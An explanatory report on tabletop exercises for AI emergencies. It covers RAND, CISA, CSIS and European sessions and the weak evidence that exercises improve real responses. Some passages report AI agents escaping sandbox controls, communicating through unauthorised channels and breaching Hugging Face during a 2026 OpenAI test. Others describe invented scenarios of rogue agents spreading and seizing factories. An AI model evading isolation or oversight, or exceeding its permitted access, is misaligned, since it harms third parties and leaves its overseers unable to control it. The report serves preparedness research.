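# Public tabletop exercises for advanced AI incidents: preparedness, fear and the private alternative

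## Tabletop exercises, AI incidents and degrees of openness

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which the people who would handle an emergency work through an invented one. A facilitator tells them what has happened, and they decide how they would respond, without deploying any staff or equipment. Hospitals, armies and banks have used the format for decades, and the US government has used it for emergencies involving AI since 2024. Most sessions are private. A public one could show citizens who would be in charge and teach them what to do, but it could also frighten them or turn them against the hosts.

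A session usually lasts a few hours. The facilitator might begin by saying that a water utility's control software has stoped obeying commands and that the vendor suspects the AI agent that maintains it. Participants answer in their own roles. The utility's manager says who she would call, and the regulator says whether he has the power to order a shutdown. The facilitator then introduces an inject, a new piece of scenario information such as a second utility with the same fault or a reporter asking whether the water is safe. Observers take notes, and afterwards the hosts write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what someone should fix. Egan, Michaels and Withers describe two uses for tabletops in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The exercises help officials write response plans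 and give them practice in using the plans they have.

Other kinds of exercise resemble tabletops. In a drill, people physically carry out a response, such as crouching under school desks or leaving an office by the fire stairs. A full-scale exercise does the same with many organisations at once, in real time, with real vehicles and often with actors playing the injured. In a forecasting wargame, players represent rival governments or companies, and each side's moves change what the others face next. Wargame organisers mostly want to know how a future might unfold, whereas a tabletop takes the emergency as given and tests the response. Actual exercises often mix these forms. The differences still matter for evidence about fear, because a child hiding under a desk and an adult watching officials talk on a video stream have quite different experiences, and a finding about one may not hold for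 the other.

### Five degrees of openness

Hosts can open an exercise to outsiders by degrees, and five are worth telling apart.

1. Secret. Outsiders learn neither the scenario nor the result. The US National Level Exercise 2020 came close to this. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did not hide that it was taking place, but the account of the scenario in Newsweek México's *EU eliminó un simulacro nacional que lo habría preparado para la pandemia* (2020) rests on leaked plans, some of them classified. They ran to more than 400 pages and described a Russian cyberattack on the electricity grid so severe that the scenario extended to the possible use of nuclear weapons.

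2. Closed, with a published report. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, held two AI tabletops in June and September 2024 through its partnership with industry. The FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir took part in the June session, and four allied countries sent observers. CISA drew on both sessions for a playbook that it published in January 2025, as Egan and colleagues recount. A playbook is less revealing than an after-action report, because it can give the resulting advice without saying who got stuck.

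3. Closed but announced. A central bank puts out a notice that it will rehearse a payments failure with the large banks on Tuesday, and publishes nothing afterwards.

4. Watched live. Event 201, a pandemic tabletop held in New York in October 2019, went out as a livestream.

5. Joined by the public. Anyone can sign up for the Great ShakeOut, a yearly earthquake drill that began in California in 2008.

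Event 201 and the ShakeOut were public in the sense that outsiders could watch or join while they happened. CISA's tabletops were private, regardless of what CISA published later.

Deciding how public an exercise should be involves several choices. The host decides whether to announce it, whether to reveal the scenario beforehand, who may watch, who may play and what to publish afterwards, and can make most of these choices independently. An agency could announce a tabletop months ahead and publish a frank after-action report but admit no spectators, or it could stream the whole exercise but keep the scenario secret until the day. The choices also carry different risks. Advance notice may stop people from mistaking a simulated message for a real one, while cameras may make an official less willing to admit that she doesn't know whether she has the authority to act. The host also doesn't fully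 control what becomes public. The scenario of the 2020 exercise appeared in a magazine, which its planners had not chosen.

### What counts as a catastrophic AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or failure causes or nearly causes serious harm. Egan and colleagues want any federal definition to separate three cases: someone attacks or compromises an AI system, someone uses AI to carry out an attack, or an AI system's failure or misuse causes problems that spread through infrastructure or endanger national security. One event can fit more than one case.

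Much of the writing on catastrophe concerns loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, defines this as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. In the first, responders can still work to contain the system and neutralise the threat, while the second calls for resilience, which requires investment beforehand. The distinction matters to scenario writers because tabletop exercises are built around decisions, and a scenario in which no decision makes a difference would teach players little and mostly frighten an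 audience.

There is no agreed number of deaths or dollars that makes an incident catastrophic, but an AI incident at the top of either of two existing scales would be catastrophic in any ordinary sense of the word. The top level of the five-level scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* means that control mechanisms have fundamentally broken down, corrective measures do not work, and people, the economy and national security suffer harm at scale. The US government grades cyber incidents from level zero, "white", to level five, "black". In *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a Newsweek article from late November 2026, Matthews describes a black incident as an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives.

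The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, fell well short of that, but it made incident response a practical subject. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, talked to one another through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI then discovered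 its role partly by accident. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs events from an OpenAI conference talk, the company found out it was the attacker when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. Tabletop exercises rehearse such matters as who notices an incident, who tells whom and how fast. The case also fits badly on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, because the agents got out of a test and the scale's middle levels depend largely on incidents in deployed systems.

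### Response plans in late 2026

An exercise tests a plan, so a host needs to know which plans exist. The best known is the US National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016 and has a draft update that CISA released in December 2024. Matthews opens with the news that the US "has drawn up plans" for a black-level attack, but the article is based on these two documents. The security newsletter *Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) also noted that week that the framework had been around for a while. CISA (2023) expected to publish the final update by the end of 2024, but public consultation on the draft closed in February 2025, and Matthews was still describing a draft 21 months later.

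CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) divides the work into four lines of effort. CISA helps victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and the FBI pursue the attackers, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence, and victims manage their own response. For incidents at severity level three or above, the agencies may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to run the federal response, while a White House group settles policy and considers what to tell the public. Afterwards, the chair of the White House group has 30 days to produce a review of the coordination group's work.

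This gives players in an exercise plenty to debate, such as the severity level and when to form the group. But the plan has serious limits for an AI catastrophe. CISA says the plan is not a step-by-step manual, and it covers only the cyber side of an incident, leaving damage to public health or physical equipment to other arrangements. Participation is voluntary outside the federal government, which normally plays no part in a private company's own response to an attack. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, and Hugging Face were both private companies. On a plain reading of the draft, OpenAI would have remained responsible for stopping the agents inside its own network.

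*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. China thus includes AI in general emergency planning, whereas the US draft treats the cyber part of an event separately. Neither approach is evidence that officials could carry out their plan under pressure.

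Somani and colleagues reported in July 2025 that governments and developers had no common framework for loss of control of AI, no consensus on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. If nobody has settled when a company must call the government, players in a tabletop exercise have to make up the rule, so they end up drafting a plan more than testing one. That can be useful, but a host who intends to invite an audience should know it in advance. The RAND study recommends that developers set up escalation protocols and train on them regularly.

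The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to CISA's incident playbooks. In a CNAS report that November, Egan and colleagues argued that this would need a working definition of an AI incident and the help of AI companies, which will probably notice trouble first. They also found that the supporting law was weak, because the statute that protected companies when they shared cyber threat information had lapsed on 30 September 2025 and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November. CISA's draft refers to a Cyber Safety Review Board that would study major incidents, but the Trump administration had dismissed its members by early 2025. Egan and colleagues proposed a full-time board to fill this role for AI, with the power to demand documents. They also called for regular tabletops with government, companies and nonprofit groups, though participation would still be by invitation.

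These findings are at least a year old, and some of the gaps may have narrowed since, but newer work gives little sign that the main one has closed. In May 2026, Gruetzemacher found that the literature on loss of control still dealt almost entirely with alignment and prevention. Two months later, Jackson warned in another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which would make responding to them a routine task.

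### Preparedness and fear

A public exercise could change two things, which should be measured separately. One is preparedness, the plans, authority, skills, equipment and public knowledge that improve the response to a real emergency. Institutions and the public can gain it independently. A regulator who discovers during a tabletop exercise that she has no power to order a shutdown has learned something valuable even if nobody is watching. A household becomes better prepared only if the exercise teaches its members a protective action, something they can do to reduce harm to themselves or others. They also need efficacy, the belief that the action works and that they can carry it out.

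Few protective actions are available to the public for AI incidents at present. Matthews repeats general federal advice to keep food, water, medication, cash and backup power, and quotes a former FBI official's warning that criminals will pose as banks during an outage. Hanging up on a caller who claims to be from the bank is a protective action that is easy to teach. Nobody has an equivalent for an AI system that has escaped its developer, beyond preparing for whatever it might break.

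The other outcome is fear, a word used loosely for anxiety, panic and backlash. Anxiety is a feeling. Panic is flight or other self-protective behaviour that ignores other people and makes the harm worse. Backlash is organised or widespread hostility to an exercise, its hosts or the policies linked to it. An anxious viewer can respond by storing water, without panicking, and a calm viewer can decide that the event is propaganda and campaign against it. An exercise might raise both preparedness and fear, and a dull one might raise neither.

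No government appears to have staged an AI catastrophe exercise for the general public, so most of the evidence on fear must come from other hazards, such as earthquakes, epidemics and armed attacks. People know roughly what an earthquake is and what to do in one, but they may not know what an AI emergency is or how to respond. Findings from the older hazards could therefore overstate or understate how much an AI exercise would frighten people.

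## How an AI incident exercise runs and what past ones found

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, has described one tabletop exercise about loss of control, called Robot Insurgency, in enough detail to follow it from the opening briefing to the findings. Ten to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and have two hours to decide what to recommend. RAND ran the scenario four times with different groups over two months beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on all four runs.

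Players arrive without preparation. RAND kept the format light so that it could repeat the exercise with many kinds of people, since nobody yet knows whose experience would be needed in an AI crisis. Each player represents the interests of one committee member's office but doesn't have to imitate the current officeholder. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. RAND set the events in late 2025 or early 2026, only months ahead, and told players to assume that technology, politics and the weak points in US networks would be much as they were on the day of the exercise.

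### Turn 1: an attack without an attacker

A subject-matter expert opens the exercise by briefing players on a fictional cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knows who is behind it. An invented intelligence assessment describes similar attacks abroad. Players can question the expert, and then the facilitator takes them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. Their imaginary staffs have already drawn up courses of action, which range from military moves against states that may be involved to shutting down digital systems.

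In all four runs, the discussion depended on who was responsible. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread. Because a government can hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, players asked for a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly, identify the AI agents' owners, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

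The request is unsurprising because RAND had withheld the attacker's identity. The more useful result is a short list of measures that players thought worth taking whoever was responsible: hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that may be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. An agency can work on these before it can identify an attacker. Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

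Every group wanted to switch off the machines at risk but doubted that the government could do it. Players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or how to reach all the companies that make and run them, some of them foreign. They wanted a list of the infrastructure to unplug first. Without one, they used the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors, which are whole industries and don't identify specific machines to switch off. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a compromised system might not obey a remote command. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights if so many products had such switches. They also asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy.

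### Turn 2: the agents are loose

A week later in the game, the expert returns and confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and started taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate with the players. The facilitator asks the group how its earlier recommendations look now and what it would do next. In some runs, players also "backcast", which means working backwards from the crisis to find what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften it.

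All four groups wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted help from abroad, including from China, and suggested that the US open a back channel on rogue AI before any crisis. They expected much of the country's infrastructure to be hard to restore and asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care. At least some players in each group thought that defending against AI-enabled attacks would also require AI, and wanted a plan for continuing research on such defences during an attack. Others asked for rules of engagement for an opponent no military has faced, or for analysis of the agents' possible goals.

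One group noticed a problem with everybody's plans. The agents would probably have got into the telephone and data networks by then, so officials might have no trustworthy way to talk to the companies and governments whose help they needed.

Players concluded that the United States had not thought through a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, or built the means to carry one out. Somani and colleagues had reached much the same view that year without running a game.

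### The public as the players imagined it

Two of the four groups chose to discuss how the public would react. In the first turn, they focused on preventing panic that would interfere with their preferred response. Once they knew about the agents, they broadened the discussion to how people might try to protect themselves. Both groups wanted a prepared plan for communicating with the public, and wanted to track what people feared and how they were likely to respond.

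The players could not agree on what the public should do. Some argued that a threat on this scale called for something like civil defence, with citizens perhaps destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that this was vigilantism and that people might wreck equipment the country needed to recover. This disagreement matters more for planning a public exercise than the worry about panic, because the host would have to tell the audience how to protect themselves, and these groups, asked to advise the president, could not agree on what to recommend.

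The discussions are not evidence that the public would panic. Players were guessing how people outside the exercise would react, and two groups never discussed the matter. Smith and colleagues don't identify which groups raised it, so readers can't tell whether the concern came from former officials who had managed real emergencies or from researchers who had not.

### Who was in the room

The officials who took part included former deputy secretaries and other senior appointees, serving military officers and civil servants, and people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. But they were outnumbered, according to the figures Smith and colleagues give for each run.

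| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom took part in the fourth run. The third run had one government staffer and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. When Smith and colleagues write that participants in all exercises wanted something, they are including both of these groups. That agreement is mildly reassuring, since it means the point didn't depend on seniority. However, RAND invited people who worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in it or were recommended by its own AI experts, so the exercises probably included few officials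 who think the whole subject is overblown.

### From notes to findings

A notetaker at each session records the discussion under three headings that RAND chose in advance: the issues that decisions depend on, the capabilities players want, and the playbooks, or prepared plans, they think someone should write. Notetakers record both explicit requests and needs that the discussion only implies. Afterwards, analysts who watched the sessions compare notes across the runs and write the after-action report.

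This is a reasonable way to collect gaps, and it will nearly always find some. It has no obvious category for the view that existing arrangements were adequate. The analysts also use their own judgement to decide what a conversation "implied". The headline findings leave out some detail as well. In their summary, Smith and colleagues report that many participants saw a need for secure communications and backup systems, but in the body of the report, the worry about compromised communications comes from a single run. RAND also adjusted the scenario and the options slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups didn't face exactly the same problem.

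### The same format with other crises

RAND has used this two-turn format for several other scenarios, and comparing them shows that the results depend strongly on the premise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs in which 119 participants faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Their top priorities were biological surveillance and early warning, whereas the Robot Insurgency players had asked for rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks. Both groups wanted better information about the threat they faced, but neither result is a basis for deciding how a government should divide money between these biological and AI capabilities.

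Players' existing beliefs also affect what they recommend. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then a leading American company claims to have built it and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended countering its progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried most about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The briefing was the same, so a host has some influence over the recommendation through the choice of players.

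Societal Warfare, which RAND ran seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, is the scenario closest to the subject of public reaction. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a scenario in which China conducts an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI, over both lost jobs and safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the same committee. They had trouble telling protest from foreign influence and took too long to decide who was responsible. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication from the federal government or much understanding of the AI systems involved.

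Players concluded that hostile stories spread because the people they reached already distrusted the government and AI companies, and that the stories didn't need to be convincing. RAND's researchers then recommended treating public trust as a national security priority, with job retraining, AI literacy and credible safety commitments from AI firms. The idea is plausible, and a host of a public exercise would want to take it seriously, because many in the audience may distrust both the host and the companies on stage. But the exercise is weak evidence for it, because the distrust was part of the scenario's premise, and the people whose distrust supposedly caused the damage were characters in a briefing. The seven committee meetings couldn't test the claim, though a survey or an experiment could.

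### Senior officials in three European capitals

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. There was one session each for senior government policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 of them playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers' government had backed and funded the company that built the model, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset.

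In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, with the same abilities and few safety limits. Any pressure ministers had learned to put on FlowGPT's developer was now useless, because the developer had no control over the new model.

Because the officials had not agreed on a threshold beforehand, they lost time debating how many AI-enabled attacks, and how severe, make a national crisis, instead of responding. They had no independent way to judge what FlowGPT could do, so they relied on the account of its developer, which had reasons not to be fully candid. National agencies had no baseline assessment of which critical systems were most exposed, so the ministers couldn't decide what to protect first. International cooperation was necessary but too slow to negotiate during the emergency. Officials suggested using public funding and government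 contracts as leverage to get more information from developers.

The officials judged that specific, practical information for those most exposed would be more useful than either a broad warning or silence. This goes further than the two Robot Insurgency groups, which agreed that a message was needed but not on what to ask of people. The officials reached this opinion in discussion, and nobody tested either kind of warning on real recipients. In a wave of cyberattacks, the most exposed are likely to be hospitals, utilities and companies, so the finding doesn't show that households can do without a general announcement. It suggests, though, that a scenario in which the authorities only tell everyone to be vigilant would give officials poor practice and bore the audience.

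### CISA's two exercises and what it disclosed

The US government's own exercises were narrower. In June 2024, the cybersecurity agency CISA brought more than 50 specialists to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour session on a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants practised sharing information and collaborating across agencies and companies. CISA announced the exercise the next day with a long list of participants and enthusiastic remarks from many of them. It did not release the scenario, which is standard practice for a tabletop, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*.

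Clayton Romans, who helped run the CISA partnership behind the exercise, told Axios that it had helped the agency work out whom to contact in the private sector about an AI incident, and had helped companies do the same with government. This was the most concrete benefit anyone described afterwards. It is modest but useful, because a large part of any response is reaching the right person.

At the second exercise, CISA tested a draft of its playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems. CISA released the finished playbook the following January and said that about 150 specialists had attended the two exercises combined. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with it.

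By September 2025, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* included the scenario for the first exercise but not the second, and it listed no after-action report for either. Within a day of the first exercise, an outsider could learn who had attended; within seven months, what advice came out of it; and within about 15 months, what scenario the participants had been given. The page did not report how well the participants did, although one of the stated objectives was to find weaknesses in government and industry response plans.

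### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a more competitive exercise with members of two House committees. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) advertised a half-hour webcast of the introductions and places for the press, and said the war game itself would be closed. According to news coverage reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), reporters received a summary of the scenario shortly before play and then had to leave so that lawmakers and staff could speak more candidly. CSIS later published its own account, so outsiders could learn the result but could not watch the lawmakers make decisions.

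The scenario began in summer 2027 with a Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. US intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. A bipartisan group of members played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. The agent's developers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

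Each side distributed a limited number of tokens across ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI and data, such as logistics software and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The members spread their defences. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, causing disruptions of about three to five days, then moved on to logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers with terminals. By the third move it was corrupting the data that planners use to forecast demand and route cargo. CSIS concluded that China could slow an American mobilisation without doing much permanent damage.

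That may well be true, but the rules account for much of the result. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of ten targets. An attacker who can respond to that layout needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four and ignore the other six. The defenders win nothing, because their lead of two on those six isn't enough. Spreading defences evenly is a bad strategy under these rules, whether or not it is one for real ports and software companies. The length of the port closures also came from the game, not from observing a port under attack.

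CSIS also concluded that the exercise had demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic China's leaders. A single session can't demonstrate that, since nobody could compare Red Kraken's moves with what those leaders would have done. CSIS's first recommendation to Congress was to encourage and fund more games with AI agents. Other recommendations, such as a lasting renewal of the law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information, have good arguments behind them that don't depend on the results of the three-round exercise.

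### Games about racing to advanced AI

The RAND and CISA exercises begin with an incident to manage, while Intelligence Rising begins years earlier and has players explore how the world might get into trouble. Teams play governments and technology companies, usually including the United States, China and firms such as Google or Baidu, as they compete to develop AI that could transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

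Several patterns recurred across the exercises. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams stole each other's algorithms or model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, and cyberwarfare was common. Blocs formed along national lines. Governments were slow and mostly reacted to events, and a side losing the race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good endings almost always required cooperation, but it was hard to achieve and players frequently cheated on it.

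The evidence from the 43 games is weaker than the number suggests, because it comes from a structured interview with the three lead facilitators about what they remembered. They had also helped run the game, which models a race and which its makers intend partly as a way to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Such a game is likely to produce races that end badly. The facilitators also observed that Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn how a particular administration would behave.

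The facilitators reported that the games had made them significantly more concerned that an AI race could lead to war. They went back and forth between optimism and pessimism about whether things would turn out well for humanity, and sometimes had trouble reconciling the pace of change in the game with their daily lives. All three already worked on AI risk and had spent many hours immersed in the material, so their reactions are weak evidence of how an outsider would respond to watching for an afternoon. But the reactions suggest that a discussion around a table can leave people more worried, even without sirens or actors.

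The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs similar games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has written about playing the AI in one of them. A prospective host can learn from his account what a session feels like to one well-informed player, but not how ordinary citizens would react to it.

### How far the results can carry

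Rich Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction. They do rather well by that standard, because a single session is enough to show that a question has no ready answer. If a room of experienced officials can't work out who may order a utility's robots offline, someone should find out before a real incident.

Even so, the host has to check whether a plan the players ask for already exists without their knowing. That could well have happened in Robot Insurgency, where two thirds of the players were analysts, some of them junior. Each missing playbook on the list is best treated as a question for the agency responsible. A finding also carries more weight when it recurs under different premises, as governments' dependence on AI companies for information did. Robot Insurgency players noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector, Two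 Moonshots players had to judge a company's claim about its own system, and the European ministers had to deal with an unreliable FlowGPT developer. CISA's participants were working on the same relationship from the government and company sides. RAND or its European arm designed three of these four exercises with much the same method, so they aren't fully independent, but the scenarios were quite different.

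These exercises are a poor basis for estimating probabilities. AI agents escaped human control in all four Robot Insurgency runs because RAND had written that into the scenario. Counts of what players did are only slightly more informative. Two of the four groups discussed the public's reaction. Even if the four had been a random sample of all possible crisis committees, which they weren't, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share that would discuss it would run from about 7 to 93 percent. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, gives further reasons for caution about war games in general: organisers rarely have the money for many runs, players' backgrounds bias the outcome in ways that are hard to measure, and players' moods vary from day to day.

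The same essay warns that games give players a strong bias toward action. The RAND format probably adds to this bias, because a group with two hours, a menu of options and a president to advise is unlikely to recommend waiting a few days. In a real emergency, waiting might be the best course, particularly when the main danger is blaming the wrong country. An audience watching such an exercise could conclude that officials would be quicker to use force than they really would be.

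A discussion also can't show whether a response would work. Robot Insurgency players could recommend isolating data centres in the first turn, but RAND had written the second turn in advance, and in it the agents spread whatever the players had recommended. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups the tools that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution, or a scenario in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. This would be an improvement, because it would show whether players with better information argue less or choose differently. But engineers would have to run tests on actual systems to find out whether anyone can build a tool that traces a rogue AI in hours, or whether isolating a data centre would stop one.

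## Whether exercises improve the response to real emergencies

Exercises can improve a later response by changing people or by changing plans. People learn their roles and meet the colleagues they will need, and both help as soon as the exercise ends. Changing a plan takes longer. The exercise has to reveal a gap, someone has to record it and then fix it, the fix has to last, and responders have to use it in a real emergency. If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed for only about a third of the gaps.

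Researchers know a good deal about how exercises reveal gaps but very little about whether they improve the response to the next real emergency. This is hard to study because catastrophes are rare, no two are alike, and nobody can rerun one with responders who hadn't practised. Most of the studies come from hospitals and public health departments, and none covers an AI emergency.

### Finding gaps

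Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 tabletop exercises they ran with American state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006. They relied on participants' self-assessments, evaluation forms and after-action reports. Such records can show where a group got stuck, but not whether it would do better next time.

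In *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022) screened 6,883 titles and selected 22 articles about rehearsals for events such as plane crashes and chemical releases. They sorted the lessons into 11 themes, including shortages of staff and equipment, breakdowns in communication, unclear roles and crowd control. These themes overlap with the lessons people draw after real disasters, which suggests that exercises reveal real problems. The evidence is weak, however, because a theme as broad as "communication" would overlap with almost any set of lessons.

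The problems an exercise can reveal also depend on its form. Nineteen of the 22 articles described live exercises, two described tabletops and one used virtual reality. Ledbury and colleagues warn that someone who only pretends to fetch the key to a cupboard, or to turn on the water for a decontamination tent, may not know how to do it in a real emergency. In a tabletop, players pretend to do nearly everything. They may well discover that two agencies both think they are in charge, but not that an emergency phone number is out of date, unless somebody dials it.

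### From a finding to a fix

Thirteen of the 22 articles reported actions that an organisation had taken or intended to take afterwards. The other nine reported none. Ledbury and colleagues suspect that many hosts treat the exercise as the goal and lose interest once it is over. They may be right, but the count is hard to interpret because it combines intended actions with completed ones, and a hospital may have fixed something without mentioning it in a journal.

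The Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017 is a clearer case. A suicide bomber killed 22 people as a crowd was leaving a concert. A year earlier, the emergency services had rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre, a nearby shopping centre, in an exercise called Winchester Accord. During the exercise, the Force Duty Officer, the police inspector in charge of the early response, had more to do than one person could manage.

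Sir John Saunders, who led the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), called an earlier exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan for such an attack, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. In 2016, an official inspector had also warned an assistant chief constable that the officer in charge of a response could have too much to do. The inquiry found that Greater Manchester Police was well aware of the problem by 2017 but had not taken adequate steps to address it, as Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* reports.

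Within 26 minutes of the bombing, the duty officer was struggling with his roles, and colleagues found it hard to reach him by phone. He told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but Saunders ruled that he "simply had too much to do", The Independent reported. Firefighters arrived 90 minutes late at the simulated bombing in 2016 and two hours late at the real one, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*.

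Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises about the duty officer's workload. The exercise succeeded in exposing a weakness that mattered a year later. Senior people already knew about that weakness, so they would have learned the same thing from another exercise. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some of the agencies involved had no system for making sure that staff learned from the exercises they attended.

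### Crimson Contagion

In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed a pandemic on a much larger scale. Crimson Contagion began with two tabletops and a seminar and ended with a four-day functional exercise in August. More than 35 real operations centres opened for the final exercise. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. In the scenario, tourists carried a new influenza virus home from China, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

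HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that federal plans put HHS in charge of the response to a pandemic but gave it no power to assign work to other departments and no money to pay them for it. Participants weren't sure whether a pandemic qualified for help under the Stafford Act, the law that releases federal disaster funds. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or drugs, and other countries would be competing for what was on the market. States didn't know how to request supplies. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used different information systems and each sent its own briefings to the White House, so participants couldn't tell which were official.

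The head of HHS's preparedness office signed the report's opening message on 9 December 2019, three weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of a new virus in China.

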